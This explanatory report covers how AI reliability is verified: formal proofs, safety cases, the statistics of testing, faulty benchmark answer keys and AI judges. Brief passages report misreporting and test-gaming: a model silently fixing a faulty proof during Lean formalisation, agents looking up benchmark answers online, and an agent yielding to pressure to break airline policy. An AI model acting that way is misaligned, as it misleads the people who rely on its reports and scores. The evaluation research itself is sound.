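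For the hospital dosing system, a proof could show that the pump never delivers more than a fixed amount of a drug per kilogram of body weight, whatever dose the AI model proposes. The limit would hold for every possible input, including ones no tester would think of. It would not protect an 8-kilogram child whose weight a nurse had entered as 80 kilograms. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivers anything would satisfy it.

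The weakest part of the programme is the model of the world. Engineers can describe a pump precisely, but nobody can write down exactly how a very ill patient will respond to a drug. If the description is wrong, the patient may be harmed even though the proof is valid. A more cautious description would allow for a wide range of responses, but if the range is too wide, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful dose is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues forecast in 2024 that research could plausibly produce practical guarantees for systems that still compete with unproven ones. Success with a pump, however, would be little evidence that the approach works for an assistant that gives open-ended advice.

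### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Proof ought to work best in mathematics, which avoids the problem of describing the physical world. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the Lean versions covered about 42% of the main results.

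OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument, along with a construction that two of the withdrawn papers depended on. Lean is good at catching such errors because it accepts only steps that follow. Human review was much slower. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the more than half that have no Lean check.

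A successful check can still mislead a reader about what the computer has checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the check had succeeded might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

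They found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one place, the paper states a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. They claim only that the Lean check cannot confirm the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

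Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. A careful reader may still be able to confirm that a particular translation is right.

Anyone who trusts Lean and only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the argument in the paper, but must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one. This takes much less work than checking the proof. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, each with a Lean proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Such a reader needs to compare only the statements of those results, and the definitions they rely on, with their formal versions, but must understand the field well enough to notice a definition that is slightly wrong.

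### Safety cases

Few AI systems will ever have a proof of everything that matters. Engineers can combine proofs with tests and other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the dosing system, the main claim might be that a harmful dose reaches a patient at most once in a million doses. Three further claims could support it:

- The AI model proposes a harmful dose at most once in 1,000. The evidence is a trial on past patients.
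- A separate program with fixed limits stops 99% of those doses. The evidence is a proof that the program enforces its limits, together with records showing how many harmful doses exceed them.
- Pharmacists stop 90% of the rest. The evidence is a test with planted errors.

Multiplying these gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million. A good reviewer would question the multiplication, because the doses that get past the fixed limits are the ones that look plausible, and pharmacists may catch only half of them. One dose in 200,000 would then be harmful and reach a patient, which is five times too often. Because the safety case sets out each assumption, the reviewer can see which one needs better evidence.

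Researchers have begun to apply safety cases to the most capable AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of these safety cases, cites a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. Such an argument holds only until the model becomes more capable.

### Where people remain

Under the engineering view, nobody has to read every output, but people still set the requirements. They decide how many harmful doses a hospital will accept, or which kinds of wrongful denial matter most. Engineers can't derive these requirements by combining outputs through voting, and they need them before they can prove that a system meets them.

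People also have to check the specification, where mistakes are especially harmful. If the insurer's formal rules leave out a patient's right to emergency treatment, every checker built to those rules will miss the same wrongful denials. This is a shared error in the table of checkers, and adding more checkers of that kind does not remove it. The insurer should have claims examiners and lawyers independently compare the rules with the policy, though Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked independently and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

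Finally, somebody has to accept the safety case and answer for the decision. OpenAI's staff did something similar for the ten results in August when they helped prepare the Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The work continues after deployment, because real failures can contradict the safety case's assumptions. Princeton CITP recommends a reporting system for AI failures like aviation's, which collects anonymous incident reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

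The engineering approach is weakest where nobody can write an adequate specification. A program can enforce the correct payment for a burst pipe, but an insurer would still need people to read some of its letters to families whose claims it has refused.

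## How much testing very high reliability takes, and who grades the tests

According to the safety case for the dosing system, at most 1 in 1,000 doses the AI model proposes would be harmful. To check that claim, a hospital has to run the model on enough past patients, and someone has to decide which doses would have done harm. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable error rate requires ten times as many trials, and before long the people or programs grading the trials make more mistakes than the system does.

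### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability e on each use, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials. Testers who see no errors in 30,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, because a system with a higher rate would pass all of those trials less than 5% of the time.

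Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a general formula, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3:

95% upper bound on e ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the trials do produce errors, a larger number replaces the 3.

| Errors seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 | Trials needed to show 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 | 3 million |
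| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

Testers should fix the length of the test before they start. Suppose they plan 30,000 trials but extend the test to 47,000 after one error and to 63,000 after a second. A system that errs exactly once in 10,000 uses would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A developer also needs a system well above the standard to have a good chance of passing. A system that errs once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials.

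Examiners who spend three minutes on each claim would need 1,500 hours to grade 30,000 decisions, which a large insurer can afford. Grading three million doses at the same speed would take 150,000 hours.

### Where testing alone stops working

For systems that run continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Aviation rules limit a single catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours. To show that an airplane meets this limit, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 2,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 500 years to fly that many hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that measuring such low software failure rates by experiment is infeasible.

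Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record predicts. If testers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. Likewise, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million hours without failing.

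Driverless cars have a much less demanding target, but it is still hard to test. Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

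### Getting more from fewer trials

These calculations assume that testers know nothing about the system beyond its test record. Engineers usually know more, and they can combine that knowledge with the trials. Suppose that, after studying the dosing system's design, they are 90% sure it errs once in 100,000 doses. They assign the other 10% to the possibility of a hidden fault that would make it err once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the fault from 10% to 0.6%.

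The result depends heavily on how often the fault the engineers fear would cause an error. If it would do so once in 5,000 doses, the same 3,000 clean trials reduce the probability that the fault is present to only about 6%. The calculation also starts from the engineers' 90% confidence, which they have to justify from the design or experience with similar systems.

Experience with an earlier version may not be good evidence of the current version's reliability, even though a company in business already has a lot of it. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) warns that a change to the system can invalidate the earlier results. He cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart.

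Simulation makes trials cheaper, and testers can concentrate them where failures are likely. Suppose the assistant makes serious mistakes only on claims that involve a disputed exclusion, which make up 1% of all claims. To show an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs to show a rate of only 1 in 100 on the disputed claims, which takes 300 clean trials instead of 30,000. But it must have good reason to believe that the other 99% of claims are safe. As Zhao notes, reweighting the results cannot make up for cases nobody tested. A simulator has the same weakness if its designers left out the situations that cause failures.

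In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a particular bad output. Researchers can estimate that probability even when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows. They extended this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

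For the insurer, this would be like testing 10,000 claims to forecast what happens in the ten million the assistant handles in a year. The forecast covers only the bad outputs the researchers thought to look for, and it assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. A factor of 1,000 is also far too small to extrapolate from a practical test to a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### Trials that match real use

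All of these methods need trials that resemble the work the system will do. Zhao draws on traditional software engineering to argue that a system's reliability always depends on who is using it. The same program can fail at different rates for two people because one often enters something that triggers a fault and the other rarely does.

In an old study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults that testers find is therefore a poor predictor of how often users will see a failure.

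Zhao therefore distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds difficult, while an examiner watches her drive in conditions meant to be like everyday traffic. Benchmarks are mostly like the lessons, because their designers pick hard tasks that expose a model's weaknesses. A model that scores 95% on hard claims could score 99.9% on ordinary ones, or much less if the ordinary ones contain something the benchmark lacks.

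The mix of tasks alone can greatly change the result. In one evaluation Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user with four questions of the easier sort for every harder one would get about 84% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. Accuracy can also depend on how prompts are formatted. In another study he cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning.

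Customers may also behave differently from the people in a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 customer-service tasks in which a simulated airline passenger pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally reliable on the wider benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline whose passengers argue more than the simulated ones would see more wrong refunds than the benchmark score suggests.

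The rule of three also requires independent trials. If an insurer writes each of 3,000 claims in ten ways and the assistant always treats the ten versions alike, the insurer has 3,000 independent trials, not 30,000. Finding no errors then shows only that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

Zhao proposes that developers state narrow claims to make such limits visible. In his invented example, a company will accept a support chatbot for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the chatbot, although its true failure rate may well be low enough. The claim covers one group of customers and one version of the service. A new model, a new prompt or a change in the documents the chatbot uses may require another assessment.

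An insurer that tested five groups of customers separately for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 150,000 trials without a failure, and might have to repeat them after an update. To reduce the testing needed, Zhao suggests statistical methods that use evidence from larger groups to help assess smaller ones, with light monitoring between full tests. He describes this as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole, and he leaves agents, whose actions change the conditions of later steps, for future work.

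### When the grader errs more often than the system

So far the calculations have assumed that someone can tell for certain whether each output is wrong. Real graders raise false alarms about correct outputs and miss some wrong ones. Suppose the assistant errs on 0.1% of claims, and its grader wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions and misses 10% of wrong ones. For 100,000 claims, the results are:

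| | Decisions | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Correct | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of decisions, and 92% of its flags are false. An insurer that reported this 1.1% as the assistant's error rate would overstate the true rate elevenfold. Even a perfect assistant would appear to err 1% of the time, so tests that rely on this grader can never show more than two nines (99%) of reliability. The grader is good by current standards, since the AI judge in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study disagreed with the reference labels on 12.3% of sentences.

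If the insurer knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the figure. With q for the share of outputs flagged, f for the false-alarm rate and m for the share of errors missed, the true error rate is

e = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

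The formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when errors are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% (impossible) |

If the false-alarm rate is uncertain by a tenth of a percentage point, the insurer therefore cannot tell a perfect assistant from one that errs at twice the true rate. The share of errors the grader misses matters much less. If it were 20% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate would rise only to 0.11%.

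To measure the grader's false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the insurer would need to test the grader on about 38,000 decisions already known to be correct. If the tolerable error rate were 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need to measure the false-alarm rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, which takes 3.8 million such decisions.

A faster remedy is to have an examiner recheck only the flagged decisions. She needs about 54 hours to reread those 1,089 decisions, compared with 5,000 hours for all 100,000. If she also wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions, and her mistakes are independent of the grader's, only about ten false flags remain. But rechecking the flags doesn't find the ten errors that the grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, the insurer must also have some unflagged decisions checked, and at this error rate only about one in 10,000 of them is wrong.

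### Faulty answer keys

A benchmark's answer key is also a grader, and auditors have found many mistakes in the answer keys of widely used benchmarks. The company Sierra built tau-bench to test customer-service agents. In its airline section, an agent talks to a simulated passenger and looks up and changes bookings in a database while following a written policy. The benchmark then compares the result with a stored answer.

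Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task by hand. In one task, the stored answer awards a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the passenger has changed or cancelled the booking, so an agent that follows the policy fails. By the count Rabanser and colleagues use, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors.

When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's average score on the airline section rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 51.3% to 72.1%. The changes also reversed the two models' ranking, putting GPT-5 ahead.

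The original benchmark also passes agents that should fail. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks. In some of these tasks the agent should refuse a refund, but the benchmark checks only that the database has not changed.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks without knowing of the earlier review. They searched records of the agents' actions for tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents failed more often. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the failed runs and checked every task themselves. They found 25 faulty tasks. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

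They also compared their list with those of the other auditors:

| Auditor | Tasks called faulty | Also on the list of 25 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The AI auditors missed very little but flagged many tasks that the researchers considered sound. Kirgis and colleagues had the AI verdicts before they made their own, so their list is not a neutral standard. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Cuadron's team as often as the human teams agreed with each other.

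Faulty answer keys are especially damaging when researchers measure reliability, because a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that models' ability to predict their own failures looked better in almost every case once the faulty tasks were removed. Removing tasks also leaves fewer trials. Even a perfect score on the 26 remaining airline tasks would show only that the error rate is below about 11%, which is not enough to establish one nine (90% reliability).

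Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble, even after careful human review. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 programming problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems.

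Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions under other names failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. If none of the 82 flawed problems could be solved honestly, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6% on the full benchmark, and the best model had reached 80.9%. However, some models had probably been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions.

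OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed most of the tests that accept wrong solutions. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed, drawing on its own review.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This time AI agents investigated the tasks first, running tests and inspecting files, and five engineers reviewed each task the agents flagged, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. They found tests that checked too little in 9.4%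 of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The AI auditors found too many faults in tau-bench by the researchers' standard, and too few in SWE-bench Pro. The audits used different models and instructions, so neither result shows a general tendency.

People can also find faults that automatic checks miss. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with emotional customers, used a program to replay the stored solution to each task, and an AI model where the result was unclear. People then read all 580 tasks and corrected 101 before release.

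AI has a clear advantage when there is too much for people to read. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and collected 2.5 billion tokens of logs, which would take a person more than 100,000 hours to read. They used AI models to search part of the logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one tau-bench agent had received leaked data, so they had to discard its results.

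In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. Leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems. Before the revision, a developer could have blamed such failures on errors in the answer key.

### Deciding what counts as success

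People can agree on what a system did in a test and still disagree about how to score it. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 trial claims. It works out 960 correctly, gets 10 wrong, and gets 30 right by finding the answers in a file that the testers forgot to remove. The error rate is 1% if the testers count those 30 as successes and 4% if they count them as failures. If they leave them out, it is 10 in 970, or about 1%, but on fewer trials.

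Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, where there may be no such file. This is their reply to the view that finding the file was clever and only results matter. An insurer therefore has good reason not to count the 30 as successes, but a company testing whether agents can break into its computers might reasonably count them.

Similar choices arise without any cheating. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study which found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because of poor code quality or readability. A chatbot that declines to answer a difficult question has made no false statement, but Zhao points out that it may still have failed to provide the service. Whether an insurer should treat "please ask an examiner" as a success depends on what it promised its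 customers.

More trials cannot answer these questions. An AI model could propose a rule and apply it consistently, but the people who bear the consequences would still have to accept it. They should accept it before seeing the results, because a developer who chooses the rule afterwards can pick the one that gives the lowest error rate.

### What would settle the question

Companies can check the predictions of methods meant to support stronger conclusions from fewer trials. An insurer could use 10,000 trial claims to forecast how many serious errors the assistant will make in the next ten million claims it handles, then publish the forecast and the outcome. Zhao calls for tests of this kind, and for controlled studies with known failure rates to see whether the calculated bounds hold as often as they should. A series of accurate forecasts would justify relying on fewer trials for similar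 systems and failures. Nobody can compile such a record for failures expected once in a billion hours, so approval at that level will still depend largely on evidence about the design.

The existing audits cannot settle who should do the grading, because nobody knows how many faults the auditors all missed. Researchers could plant known faults in a sound benchmark and have people, AI models and mixed teams search for them separately. They would have to plant some faults that the AI models' developers had not thought of, and count false alarms as well as misses. If AI models alone did as well as the mixed teams on several such benchmarks, developers would have little reason to keep paying people to check answer keys.

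## Whether AI judges can stand in for human ones

An AI judge can be more accurate than the people it would replace and still make mistakes they would have caught. An insurer that wants an AI judge to grade its claims assistant therefore needs to know how many errors the judge and the insurer's examiners each make, and how much those errors overlap. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments provide some evidence on both.

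### Dividing 1,918 sentences between people and an AI judge

Jain and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.5 Pro model to split each sentence into factual claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The most common verdict became the judge's rating, and the share of usable runs with that verdict became its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 40 usable runs, the confidence was 75%.

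They also had 475 people with no special skill in fact-checking, recruited through the online platform Prolific, rate the sentences. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, the majority vote on each sentence 80.6%, and the AI judge 87.7%.

The AI judge did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdicts for the rest.

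| Correct verdicts | 1,638 sentences with higher AI confidence | 280 sentences with low AI confidence | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| AI judge, with people deciding the 280 | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, and rounding explains why the last figure differs slightly from the paper's 91.3%. People added 31 correct verdicts without help and 68 with it. The 280 sentences were only 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI judge's errors, so a small amount of human work had a large effect. But the AI judge also made about 125 errors on sentences that people never decided, so even perfect raters could have raised the total only to 93.5%.

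### Help that improves human ratings and help that harms them

In the last row of the table, people saw the web pages and quotations that the AI judge had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Jain and colleagues chose this form of help after testing nine forms against no help. It raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and did not fall when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

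People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict judged 86% of the sentences correctly when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. These effects cancelled out, leaving no significant gain overall. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance. Showing people two opposing AI arguments avoided it but did not make their judgments more accurate.

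Practice may explain part of the gain in the last row, because that round was open to people who had taken part before. By a later round, the same pool of raters had raised their individual accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7%. When their majority vote decided the 280 sentences, total accuracy was almost the same without help (90.3%) as with the evidence (90.5%). Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An insurer that tests such help on new examiners would have to test it again once they had gained experience.

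The experiments have other limits. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. They also report two figures for the first majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. If the higher figure is correct, practice improved the vote very little. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and people might add less to a newer AI judge.

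The reference labels came from a separate group of people trained in fact-checking. The results therefore show that the AI judge did better than ordinary online raters, but not that it could do better than trained ones, because the scoring counted any disagreement with the trained raters as the judge's error, even if the judge was right.

### A field test in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system's risk scores to set how many radiologists read a mammogram in ordinary medical practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier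 mammograms, the places the system had marked as suspicious.

Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the reading workload in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, including the cancers that doctors diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
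| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Not all of the extra detections are a benefit, because some tumours found by screening would never have caused harm.

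Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some of them grew only after the screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's purpose, but it doesn't show that AI reduced the number of missed cancers. Such cancers are rare, so the estimate is imprecise even with 106,000 women.

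At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the trial supports replacing the second human reader in most cases but does not show what would happen without the first. In the Google DeepMind experiments, by contrast, the AI judge decided 85% of the sentences alone.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Sometimes an insurer needs only the assistant's overall error rate and not a reliable verdict on every claim. It can then have the AI judge mark a large number of claims and use a small human sample to correct the result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

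share correct = average AI verdict on the large set + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the small set

where a verdict is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the AI judge marks 100,000 claims and calls 96.0% of the decisions correct. Examiners and the AI judge both mark a further 1,000 claims, which the insurer has chosen at random:

| | AI judge: correct | AI judge: wrong |
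|---|---|---|
| Examiner: correct | 935 | 12 |
| Examiner: wrong | 27 | 26 |

On these 1,000 claims, the examiners rate 94.7% of the decisions correct and the AI judge rates 96.2% correct. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the assistant is 96.0% − 1.5 points = 94.5%. The insurer does not need to know the judge's error rates in advance, because the sample supplies the correction.

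The AI verdicts also make the estimate slightly more precise. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with the 1,000 human verdicts alone, and adding the AI verdicts lowers it to about 1.2. If the insurer gives the AI verdicts their best weight, about 65% here, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,450 human verdicts.

With unlimited AI verdicts, the gain depends only on the correlation ρ between the human and AI verdicts:

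gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ² is about 0.31, although the judge and the examiners agree on 96.1% of the claims. Most of that agreement is on claims that were decided correctly. A judge that approved every decision would agree with the examiners on 94.7% of the claims and add no information.

### Why the saving is at most about half

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The tester then still needs at least half as many human verdicts as before, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

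An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the assistant gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags the 100 wrong decisions and 100 correct ones, so only half its flags are right, and the gain is a factor of 1.98. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong decisions and raises 50 false alarms, the gain is only 1.32.

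This limit matters most for very reliable systems. If the assistant errs once in 10,000 claims, the AI judge must err less often than that before the insurer can save more than half of the human verdicts. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

The theorem applies when each verdict is either right or wrong, the tester chooses the cases for human marking at random, and the tester wants an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. A slightly weaker version covers graded scores. Testers can save more than half if they change one of these conditions or use a better judge.

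A developer can use its best model to judge an assistant that runs on a smaller, cheaper one. The developer may also be able to give the judge information the assistant lacks, such as the result of a later appeal, which could make the judge more accurate even if both run on the same model.

Testers can also choose which cases people check. In the example where all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, people who read only the 200 flagged claims would find all 100 of the judge's errors, while a random sample of 200 claims would contain about two. They would also have to read some unflagged claims to find out what the judge misses.

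Another option is to accept a small bias in return for a steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They use human verdicts to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates and keep the estimated rates within it. The mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human verdicts were scarce. However, if the range is wrong, the correction will be wrong too, and more AI verdicts will not reveal the error.

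The limit also does not apply to dividing cases by confidence, as Jain and colleagues did, because they were trying to get individual verdicts right rather than estimate an average.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human verdicts needed to test an AI judge by selecting which cases people mark. The method draws 20 random samples of cases and compares the judge with other AI models on each. People then mark the sample whose result is closest to that for the full set. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer human verdicts than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The method works as long as a sample that represents the judge's disagreements with the other models well also represents its disagreements with people.

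### Biases that testers can measure and remove

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish AI judges as a substitute for human raters. It also documented biases in AI judges, which tend to favour answers shown in a particular position, longer answers, and their own answers.

Newer models have biases too. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels and similar material to one of them. On one set of questions, where the right verdict was always a tie, GPT-5.5 chose the version with sources 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels alone had a much stronger influence than added text, so extra length did not explain the effect.

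A bias does not always mean that people have to do the judging. If a judge favours the first answer, a tester can have it judge each pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may really be better. To correct for length, developers often treat each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model as

score = quality + bias × length

Suppose an AI judge's choices put a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may be adding a point for length. Both explanations predict the same choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that no number of comparisons can tell the two explanations apart as long as each answer has only one version. The usual correction methods still produce an estimate of the bias, but only by assuming that length and quality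 are unrelated.

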